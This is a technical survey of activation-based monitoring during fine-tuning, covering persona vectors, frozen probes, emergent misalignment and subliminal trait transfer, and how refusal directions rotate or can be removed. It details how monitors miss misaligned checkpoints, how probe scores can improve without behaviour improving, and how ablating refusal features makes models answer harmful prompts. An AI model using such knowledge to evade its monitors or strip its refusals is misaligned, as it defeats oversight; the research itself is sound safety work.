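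The same test included a single frozen persona vector for "evil", built with the method of Chen and colleagues. It missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones. Its AUC for telling dangerous checkpoints from safe ones was 0.939, compared with 0.959 for a detector that used only the length of the change in mean activation and ignored its direction. The harmful datasets had moved the models further, so a correlation between shift along a direction and trait expression across such datasets could come largely from the overall amount of change. A study that reports such a correlation should show that the direction adds information beyond the amount of change.

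### Benign training also moves the reading

To separate the effect of harmful content from that of training in general, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benign answer to each prompt in a dataset of dangerous advice on extreme sports. Models trained on the dangerous answers were misaligned in 7.4% to 26.4% of cases, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on the benign ones. Yet the benign runs drifted 72% as far as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. The detector that used all seven shifts distinguished the two kinds of run better. In Llama, it predicted 21% as much misalignment for the benign runs as for the dangerous ones.

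Longer training makes the problem worse. Each model trained for 626 steps on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and misalignment stayed below 6% throughout. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints from these runs.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar effect in output probabilities. Training on bad data from four domains raised the average log-probability of a set of prewritten misaligned answers by 128.2. Training on benign data of the same quantity and variety raised it by 115.2. Yet a judge rated 26.9% of answers from the model trained on bad data as misaligned, compared with 1.0% from the model trained on benign data. Without the benign comparison, most of the first rise would have been wrongly attributed to the data being bad.

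The size of the drift is also hard to compare between training methods. In the trait-space study, drift built up over roughly 60 steps of LoRA training. Under full fine-tuning, which updates all the original weights, it levelled off within 10 steps, so its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. This is probably because activations move much further per step when every weight can change, though the learning rate would also matter. Detectors calibrated on LoRA training still ranked fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at their original threshold they missed more than 21% of the dangerous ones.

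A correlation across runs is of limited use for judging a single run. If the shift and the judged trait have a correlation of 0.9, predictions of the trait from the shift still have a typical error of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 standard deviations of the trait score. The correlation can also be high because the harmful runs moved a lot and the benign runs barely moved, even if the shift orders the runs within each group poorly. The starting point matters too, because the shift measures only change since checkpoint 0. Monitors calibrated on clean starting models failed to detect misalignment in models that were already misaligned when training began.

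### Changing the drift during training

An experiment that controls the drift can provide evidence that a correlation cannot. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model whose system prompt makes it love owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers without the prompt may then also prefer owls.

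Their frozen direction is in a different space from the ones discussed so far. Let ℓ_t be a list of normalised log-probabilities that checkpoint t assigns to a fixed set of answers. The researchers used the original model to find a fixed weighting w that separates the effect of the owl prompt from that of neutral prompts. The centred drift score is

d_t = w · (ℓ_t − ℓ_0)

so every student starts at zero.

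To see how drift relates to the learned preference, the researchers sorted the teacher's sequences by how much more probable the owl prompt made them, split them into six equal groups, and trained a student on each. In Qwen, students trained on the top groups ended with the highest drift coordinates, and the preference for owls fell sharply in the lower groups. In Llama, only the top group produced a noticeably stronger preference.

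They then added a penalty to the training loss:

λ [max(0, d_t − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − d_t)²]

The penalty is zero while the drift stays between the two limits, τ_low and τ_high. Beyond either limit, it grows with the square of the distance from that limit, scaled by the constant λ. The table gives average results for students trained on data from a teacher of the same model.

| Model and trait | Drift, ordinary training | Drift, with penalty | Trait rate before training | After ordinary training | After training with penalty |
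|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owls | +7.39 | −0.01 | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, whales | +12.18 | −0.08 | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, dogs | +2.94 | +0.18 | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen, malicious responses | +1.60 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, owls | +7.77 | −0.03 | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama, tigers | +4.68 | −0.05 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Holding the drift near zero removed most of the preference where ordinary training had produced a strong one. The penalty reduced Qwen's accuracy on the number task very little, but it lowered Llama's by about four percentage points in the animal experiments. For comparison, the researchers tried a general penalty on changes to the model's output distribution. Reducing Qwen's malicious responses as much with this penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points, which suggests that the targeted penalty does more than limit change in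 general. The researchers also ran checks with reworded probes.

The result is still weaker evidence about activations than it may seem, because the score comes from output probabilities, so a penalty on it constrains what the model would write fairly directly. The score also does not always match behaviour. Llama drifted a long way toward tigers with little change in preference, and 6.4% of Qwen's responses were malicious even though its average drift was zero. In another experiment, Gemma students trained on numbers from a malicious Gemma teacher gave 8.2% malicious responses, despite a drift of −0.59.

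Interventions on activations have had mixed results. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from an untouched Qwen model by contrasting a reckless speaker with a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the extracted directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have affected more than misalignment.

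In discussing this result, Nadaf cites *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), where acting on a persona direction had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction from models' activations while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, and stopped subtracting it before testing them. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Subtracting random directions of the same length did not raise the rate. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the subtraction by pushing the models further along the misalignment direction. These experiments are evidence that persona directions matter for how misalignment develops, but they do not show how much misalignment a given shift along them represents.

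### The training method can change the sign

In the same study, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and ran the same training on secure code as a control. They also measured the drift itself by computing the cosine between the change in mean activation and a misalignment direction. The cosine is the shift along that direction divided by the length of the whole change, so it measures how much of the movement lies along the direction.

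The researchers used two directions. The first separates misaligned from aligned answers. It is the same for every comparison, but it comes from LoRA-trained models that had become misaligned rather than from checkpoint 0. The second is an evil persona vector built from the original instruction-tuned model with the method of Chen and colleagues. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned model after training on insecure code. A higher LoRA rank means larger added matrices. The first cosine uses the same answers the researchers used to estimate the first direction, and the second uses separate answers written by the original model.

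| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine with first direction | Cosine with evil persona vector, separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The first cosine follows the misalignment rate closely, and it changes sign under full fine-tuning. In the control, full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model against the direction almost as much as insecure code did, with an average cosine of −0.065 compared with −0.073. The negative sign therefore came from the training method, or something else the two runs shared, and not from the insecure code. This result does not support the reading that full fine-tuning made the model less evil.

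The second cosine is a more direct test of a frozen persona vector, and it is negative in every row. The rank-1 model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, yet its activations had moved slightly away from "evil". A developer who relied on the sign alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The comparison with the control still worked, because after LoRA training, the model trained on insecure code was higher along the direction than the one trained on secure code.

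A large general shift probably explains much of this. Training the instruction-tuned model moved it back toward the base model with either method and either type of code, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80. Squaring these cosines shows that 56% to 64% of the shift's squared length lies along the direction toward the base model. Only about 1% lies along the misalignment direction in the rank-32 model. A small overlap between the general shift and a persona vector could therefore outweigh the part of the shift that reflects the trait.

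The sign change seems to depend on the model and the data as well as the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same 32-billion-parameter model misaligned in about 22% of answers. In the smaller models of the trait-space study, full fine-tuning and LoRA produced drift in nearly the same direction on all the dangerous test runs, with a cosine of at least 0.91. To interpret one shift, a developer needs a control run with the same model and method on benign data of the same kind.

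A model can move further along a frozen direction than its control without giving more misaligned answers. For one random seed, a model trained with LoRA on insecure code and its secure-code control both gave 0.12% misaligned answers, but the insecure-code model moved 6.6 units along the first direction, compared with 2.0 for the control.

Behaviour can also change in ways the chosen direction does not capture. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about a third. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* links misalignment to some other internal features becoming less active, as well as to misaligned-persona features becoming more active. Strengthening some of the suppressed features made the models behave better again. A frozen "evil" direction could miss the drop in these features if it does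 not overlap with them.

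## When does a frozen probe stop reading what it was trained to read?

A frozen direction is useful only if it still separates the two contrastive sets at the new checkpoint. A researcher can check this by running labelled data through that checkpoint and comparing the frozen probe with one refitted there. If only the frozen probe does badly, the property is still readable but the old probe no longer fits. If both do badly, a linear probe may no longer be able to recover the property.

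### The precedent in continual learning

Researchers used this comparison in continual learning before they used it on language models. There, a network learns several tasks in turn, and its accuracy on the earlier ones often collapses. Researchers usually measured this forgetting with the network's original output head, the final layer that turns its features into answers for one task. But *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) points out that this head can fail even when the network has forgotten nothing. If later training only changed the order of the features, the old head would give useless answers, but a newly trained head would be as accurate as the old one had been.

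The paper instead fitted one linear classifier to the network's features before the later training and another after it. In one experiment, a network learned to classify part of an image dataset and then the rest. The original head's accuracy on the first part fell from 85% to 63%, while the refitted classifier's fell by only 5.7 percentage points. The original head is equivalent to a frozen probe here, and refitting recovered most of the lost accuracy.

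The original head could also hide real differences between networks. After training on ten tasks in sequence, a network four times as wide as another scored 70.5% on the first task with a refitted classifier, compared with 64.8% for the narrower one. With their original heads, the two scored 21.2% and 20.8%.

These were small image classifiers, so the results are a precedent for the method but not evidence about language models. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a later paper on continual learning, repeats the caution that a refitted probe's success does not by itself show that useful knowledge of the task remains.

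### Fine-tuning damages many probes, quantisation few

The largest test on language models is Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan fitted probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether the stakes are high, and whether it is one of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the last property "refusal-compliance", although its labels describe the request, not the model's reply.

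The twelve updates included five kinds of quantisation and three LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan also tested the same three fine-tunes with the added matrices merged into the original weights, and one QLoRA fine-tune, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantised model. Each probe read one of six layers, and Duan fitted it five times on different subsamples of the data. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 tests.

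A large drop means that the frozen probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
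| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is clear in both models, but the exact percentages for fine-tuning deserve less weight. Merging the LoRA matrices makes almost no numerical difference, so the merged tests nearly duplicate the LoRA tests. The remaining fine-tuning results come from only four training conditions per model, each tested many times. These results describe those conditions well but are weak evidence of how often other fine-tunes will damage a probe.

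The rate of large drops also varied widely among the four properties. Over all twelve updates, large drops occurred in 57.1% of the tests for personal information, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the rate under fine-tuning alone was at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

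Part of this spread arises because AUC is less sensitive to lost separation near its maximum. The median probe for refusal-compliance started at an AUC of 0.993. If its scores are bell-shaped and it loses a fifth of its separation, its AUC falls to 0.975. The median probe for personal information started at 0.848, and the same loss takes it to 0.794, which counts as a large drop. This doesn't explain the whole spread, because under the same assumption the median changes in AUC correspond to losing about 8% of the separation for refusal-compliance and 31% for personal information. One of the three LoRA fine-tunes also trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may have changed the activations that probe reads.

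Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 of the tests to see whether the properties were still readable. The median retrained probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would be brought back to 0.898. Duan concludes that the information usually survives but the frozen probe no longer lines up with it. A repair that needed no new labels supports this conclusion. However, the 42 tests are less than 2% of the total, and the median doesn't show how poor the recovery was in the worst cases.

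Most of these probes read the last token of the prompt, whereas persona vectors usually average over the response. In a smaller check with 12 tests, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. A frozen sycophancy direction may therefore degrade more than the main results suggest.

### Probes that survived a large rotation

Tsatsos found that frozen probes degraded far less after much heavier training. DeepSeek had trained the distilled models on 800,000 samples produced with its larger R1 model, and the chat models had gone through their developers' full post-training. The probes' AUC barely changed on XSTest, and it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, another benchmark that contrasts toxic requests with benign ones that sound harmful.

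The table gives the XSTest results. The share kept is the frozen probe's separation on the successor divided by the separation of a probe trained on the successor. This share equals the cosine in the idealised case described earlier, where only rotation causes a loss.

| Successor | Angle | Cosine | Share kept | AUC on base model | Frozen AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.82 | 98% | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
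| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.82 | 88% | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.86 | 92% | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.86 | 95% | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.83 | 91% | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.91 | 90% | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.95 | 88% | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
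| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.96 | 99% | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The angle doesn't reliably predict how well the frozen probe works. The distilled maths model had one of the largest rotations, but its frozen probe kept 98% of the available separation. The 14-billion-parameter chat model had one of the smallest, and its frozen probe kept 88%. Although that probe separated the two classes less well than a refitted one would, its AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926 because the classes had become easier to separate.

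The estimates are too imprecise to rule out small losses. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and for the distilled maths model the nominal 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045. Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is wider because the training sets behind the eight estimates overlap heavily.

To see whether a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he divided the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, in every possible way, and labelled each prompt by its set. The other three labels were whether the prompt began with "How", whether it had a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth. The prompt-length direction rotated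 more than the safety direction in every family. Directions in these models therefore generally rotate about this much, so the safety direction's rotation is not evidence that distillation changed how the models represent harmfulness in particular.

A probe can also keep working after an update because it detects something simple, such as alarming words. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base-model probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, with Llama's probe only 0.03 above the classifier.

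At their default threshold, the base-model probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which a successor can probably preserve easily because the prompt's wording stays the same. After distillation, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts, so their decisions changed even where their AUC was stable.

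### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of property explains some of the disagreement. On XSTest, the only dataset the two studies share, their results nearly agree, and the median AUC of Duan's frozen probes fell by only 0.005. But the choice of property can't explain all of the disagreement, because Duan's probes for harmfulness, which is close to what Tsatsos studied, failed fairly often.

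The training data probably matter too. Duan's harmfulness probes degraded mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 after training on the removal of personal information. But the personal-information probes degraded under all three of the updates that Duan examined most closely, so a probe can degrade even when the new data concern something else. Distillation on reasoning samples is a larger intervention than any of these fine-tunes, but it does not target how a model handles harmful requests.

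The probes also read at different positions. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, which belongs to the template that follows the user's text. Tsatsos used raw text and averaged over its last eight tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes at both kinds of position, using base models and their final post-trained versions. Probes for the authorship of a text transferred with little loss at positions inside the text. Averaged across models, their separation was at most 0.15 standard deviations below a refitted probe's at any depth. At the position after the text, where the model prepares its answer, transfer was partial, and for one model and dataset it almost disappeared. Post-training had changed how the models used the text more than how they represented it.

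The choice of layer explains less. Duan counted all six layers, while Tsatsos chose the best layer for each test. But when Tsatsos checked every layer of every network with a simpler mean-difference probe, the worst average loss was only 0.030.

Other results with released models are closer to Tsatsos's. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports 18 tests of 16 public updates. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes met Duan's criteria for failure. Half of the tests used raw text and half used another input format, so the format alone cannot explain Duan's large drops.

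In this study, the thresholds were much less stable than the AUC. At the 1% target, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. When the researchers extended the first group of tests to other layers, a rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 1.9% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

No experiment has varied the property, the data and the token position one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The warmth training from the earlier example is more like Duan's fine-tunes than like distillation, because it uses a narrow dataset that bears directly on the monitored trait, and the sycophancy direction comes from responses. A developer doing this kind of training will probably need to check the frozen direction.

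### Why refitting does not divide the loss into rotation and forgetting

Reinforcement learning can also make a frozen probe worse. Tsatsos examined some models trained this way, but their activations had barely moved from those of the base models, so the results don't show whether a probe still works after activations change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives a clearer case. The model is given a list of items, each paired with a word, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the items. A probe at the last token of the question predicts the correct word.

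Over the training run mentioned earlier, which rewarded correct code, the frozen probe's accuracy fell by 0.150 and the refitted probe's by 0.072. These drops do not show that rotation caused the difference of 0.078, or that the remaining 0.072 is lost information.

A frozen probe can fall behind a refitted one when the class means have not moved at all. Take the two-coordinate model again, with the eliciting mean at (4, 0), the suppressing mean at (0, 0) and a spread of 2 along the first coordinate. Suppose this time that the second coordinate is 0 for every text. Further training then adds the same random noise, with a standard deviation of 3.46, to both coordinates of each activation. The means stay where they were, so the difference-of-means direction has not rotated. But the spread along the first coordinate grows to

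√(2² + 3.46²) = 4

and the frozen probe's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, exactly as it did after the 60-degree rotation in case C. A refitted logistic probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and brings the AUC back to 0.92.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) provides evidence that real changes are more complicated than a rotation. Probes for a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A map fitted on unlabelled activations restored their performance, but rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. Correcting the rest required stretching or otherwise distorting the activations.

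Worse performance from the refitted probe is equally hard to interpret. Suppose half of the sycophantic examples move to 4 on some coordinate and half to −4, while the honest ones stay near 0. No single threshold on that coordinate separates the classes well, but distance from zero does. The information is still there in a form that a linear probe cannot use. A refitted probe may also do worse because the activations are noisier and there are too few labelled examples to compensate.

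Training can also make a refitted probe more accurate. In another experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a refitted probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base OLMo-2-7B model to 0.953 after the model's first stage of fine-tuning. A refitted probe can therefore outperform a frozen one because the new checkpoint represents the property more clearly, even if the frozen probe is as accurate as before.

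The reinforcement-learning result is good evidence that such training can make a frozen probe a worse fit, but not that it does so for value-related traits. The probe tracks a pairing that appears in the prompt, and a trait such as sycophancy may behave differently. It is also uncertain whether the property became harder to read, because a related measurement in the paper showed no detectable trend in a held-out probe over 2,400 steps of code training.

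### When a falling AUC is the right reading

Researchers assign the labels used to compute an AUC, and those labels may no longer match what the model represents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic documents written to give them quirks such as self-promotion. The documents also mention invented companies and people. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers either trained the chat model directly or trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

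They then applied probes from the unmodified chat model to statements about which people and things are real. The probes' AUC for telling real from fictional fell from 0.84 before the training to 0.65 after direct training and 0.75 with the added weight changes. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC stayed between 0.82 and 0.84.

The frozen probes may still have been working. When asked to complete sentences about whether Harry Potter is real or fictional, the directly trained Qwen model gave "real" a 55% probability, up from 1% before training. With the added weight changes, the probability was 25%. A probe that correctly reads what the model treats as real should now score Harry Potter higher, which lowers its AUC because he is still labelled "fictional". Part of the fall may also come from a poor fit, and the AUC cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Labels that depend on the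 model's own behaviour make the AUC even harder to interpret because they can change too.

When developers use a frozen score as a training target, the score can also improve without the behaviour improving, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found.

### The same feature can respond to different text

A frozen feature can also stay active and usable while the texts that activate it change. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Drift* using sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. The researchers trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models, with 100 features active at a time, and applied them unchanged to the corresponding chat models.

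The dictionaries transferred well by the usual test, with reconstruction error only about 7% to 9% worse than for comparable data or dictionaries. The researchers then looked at the tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up roughly 13% to 17% of tokens in ordinary text. On these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios of 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 on the same token.

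Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a fixed dictionary through a training run. The same ratio fell from 1 to 0.716, while the share of variance the dictionary failed to explain rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. Because the ratio fell smoothly, there was no sudden break from which a researcher could tell that the features had begun to respond differently.

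Galichin and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect behaviour, using refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In both the base model and the chat model, they ranked the features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared on both lists. They then combined each set of 64 into the closest possible match to the chat model's refusal direction, and removed that combined direction from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's features.

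The features that control refusal in the chat model therefore already existed in the base model's dictionary, but most of them did not respond especially strongly to harmful requests in the base model. Some of the difference between the two lists may come from how the prompts were formatted. The chat model's prompts used its chat template and the base model's used a plainer format, so the activations also came from different tokens.

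What a frozen trait direction measures could change in the same way. After warmth training, a sycophancy direction might still separate flattering replies from honest ones, but also respond to any reply that comforts the user. If neither contrastive set contains such replies, the direction's AUC will stay the same while its scores on ordinary conversations rise. To notice this, the developer would have to score a wide range of ordinary text with the frozen direction at both checkpoints and read the texts that score highest.

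## What does re-extracting the direction at each checkpoint show?

Re-extracting the direction at each checkpoint ensures that it comes from the model it is applied to, whereas a frozen probe may no longer fit. However, the researcher then has a series of directions to compare instead of one fixed scale. The comparison covers only changes in how the two contrastive sets differ, because a shift common to both cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

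### Four measurements of one direction

The researcher can measure a new direction's angle to the original, its length, how well it separates examples not used in the extraction, and how adding it to the activations or removing it from them changes the model's behaviour.

The angle, usually reported as a cosine, shows how far the direction has rotated. It doesn't show whether the change is good or bad, or whether the trait has grown.

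The length ‖v_t‖ is the class gap along the new direction. It grows if the two sets move apart, but also if all activations get larger. It depends too on how much the individual examples agree. With paired data, v_t is the average of many difference vectors, one for each pair. If each has length L, any two have an average cosine of c, and there are many pairs, then

‖v_t‖ ≈ L √c

For L = 10, the length is 8 if c is 0.64 and 4 if c is 0.16. So the length can halve while the two members of each pair stay as far apart as before. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of agreement between pairs to explain why some vectors steer poorly. If the differences within pairs point in many directions, the average difference is a poor guide to the change any one pair would need.

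How well a direction separates the classes, usually measured by AUC, depends on the direction's length relative to the spread of the examples. In an exploratory report on LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace extracted directions for harmful requests at 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The directions grew longer early in pretraining, then shrank, and settled after roughly 100,000 to 200,000 steps. The examples also moved closer to their class means, and the AUC on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum throughout.

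The effect on behaviour depends on what later layers do with the direction, which the other three measurements don't capture. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts. The more closely a concept was aligned with the model's output, the more steering could change the output probabilities, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Steering with a mean difference failed for concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output.

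Case C shows that the four measures need not change together. The 60-degree rotation lowers the cosine to 0.5 but leaves the length and a refitted probe's AUC unchanged. Steering with the new direction works as well as before if the later layers have adapted to the rotation, but a push of the same size has half the effect if they still respond only to the first coordinate.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probes that the researchers kept refitting during fine-tuning rotated by up to about 90 degrees as they followed the changing activations. A large rotation can also occur as a useful direction forms. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), directions for emotions began to steer the model at about the same time as their cosine similarity between checkpoints suddenly dropped.

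### Persona vectors form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues re-extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at their 17 OLMo-3 checkpoints. They tested each vector by steering the checkpoint it came from as it continued 20 neutral prompts, ten times each. The steering effect is the judge's average trait score, out of 100, with the vector minus the average without it.

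Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model's text was either incoherent or didn't express the trait, so the representations may have formed earlier than the method could detect. The traits also developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect almost at once, while the humorous one still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

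As controls, the researchers also steered with random directions and with vectors built from the same responses but with shuffled labels. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect as the controls. At one setting, the sycophancy vector raised the score by 42.5 points, while the controls mostly lowered it. This is good evidence that the early vectors carry something specific to the trait.

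The directions still changed a great deal afterwards. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. The cosine then rose steadily, with the largest increases early on. Even the early vectors steered the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, though later ones generally had more effect.

The researchers applied the pretraining vectors to the model after each of three post-training stages to see where the steering effect changed. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the steering effect for impoliteness and increased it for the other three traits. DPO then reduced the effects for evil and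 sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

These are falls in the effect of steering, which is different from how much the model expresses the trait without it. If the evil score without steering is 2 both before and after DPO, and the score with steering falls from 40 to 20, then the same steering has become less effective, but the model's ordinary answers are no less evil. The rise after supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. The paper suggests that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but all the vectors in this comparison came from the base model. The researchers also used a chat format and a newly tuned steering strength for the post-trained models, and either could have contributed to the rise.

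### Does successful steering show that the representation is the same?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that directions formed in pretraining carry over into the post-trained model. The steering results support only the weaker claim that steering the finished model along a direction extracted from an early checkpoint still produces the trait.

An early unit vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction has a component of 0.3 along that direction and 0.95 perpendicular to it. If a researcher scales this vector to half the typical length of an activation and adds it, the activation moves by 0.15 of that typical length along the final direction and by 0.48 perpendicular to it. The movement along the final direction may be large enough to produce the trait by itself, or the perpendicular movement may produce similar text in a different way. Steering with each component separately would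 help to distinguish these explanations.

Ablation is a stricter test here. Removing the early direction from the activations would leave 95% of the final vector's length intact, so the model could probably still express the trait. An early vector can therefore be enough to produce a trait that hardly depends on it.

A cosine of 0.3 is still far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Sampling noise also lowers cosines, so the true angle may be smaller than the measured 73 degrees. But several different directions can produce the same trait within a single model. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited "evil" in three different ways at the final pretraining checkpoint, the three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet all of them steered the model toward the trait.

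Vectors extracted early in training don't always work on the post-trained model. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the vectors rotated less over the available checkpoints than in OLMo-3, but "evil" vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

Maruyama and Pace also got a different result with OLMo-3 itself. Their earliest harmfulness directions made the Instruct model incoherent, and scaled-down versions did not reliably change how often it refused. Directions began to have a modest, predictable effect around step 100,000, compared with about step 3,000 for the first persona vectors. They tested only six checkpoints, so this onset is approximate.

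The two results are compatible because the directions measure different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used text that the model had written in character and a judge had checked, and measured the trait itself. Maruyama and Pace used fixed requests and measured refusals, which are an indirect sign of harmfulness. Pushing the model toward "harmful" made it refuse more, presumably because it treated the request as more dangerous. The early transfer was therefore shown for character traits, and a direction for the content of requests may take longer to become useful.

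### Does a rotating refusal direction explain lost safety?

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, used re-extraction to study why ordinary fine-tuning makes chat models less safe. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs (passes through the data). At several points during training, they re-extracted the refusal direction from malicious and benign instructions and compared it with the original.

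The direction rotated in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. In the Llama models the rotation tended to increase with depth, but in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers. Because this direction plays a large part in refusal, Du and colleagues guessed that its rotation was one cause of the loss of safety.

To test the guess, they added a penalty to the training loss for any change from before training in each training example's projection onto the original refusal direction, at every layer and for every token of the answer. They tried either a mild penalty throughout training or a strong one at the start followed by ordinary training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful prompts.

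| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

The penalty also brought the re-extracted directions closer to the originals, and accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. Du and colleagues take this as strong support for their guess.

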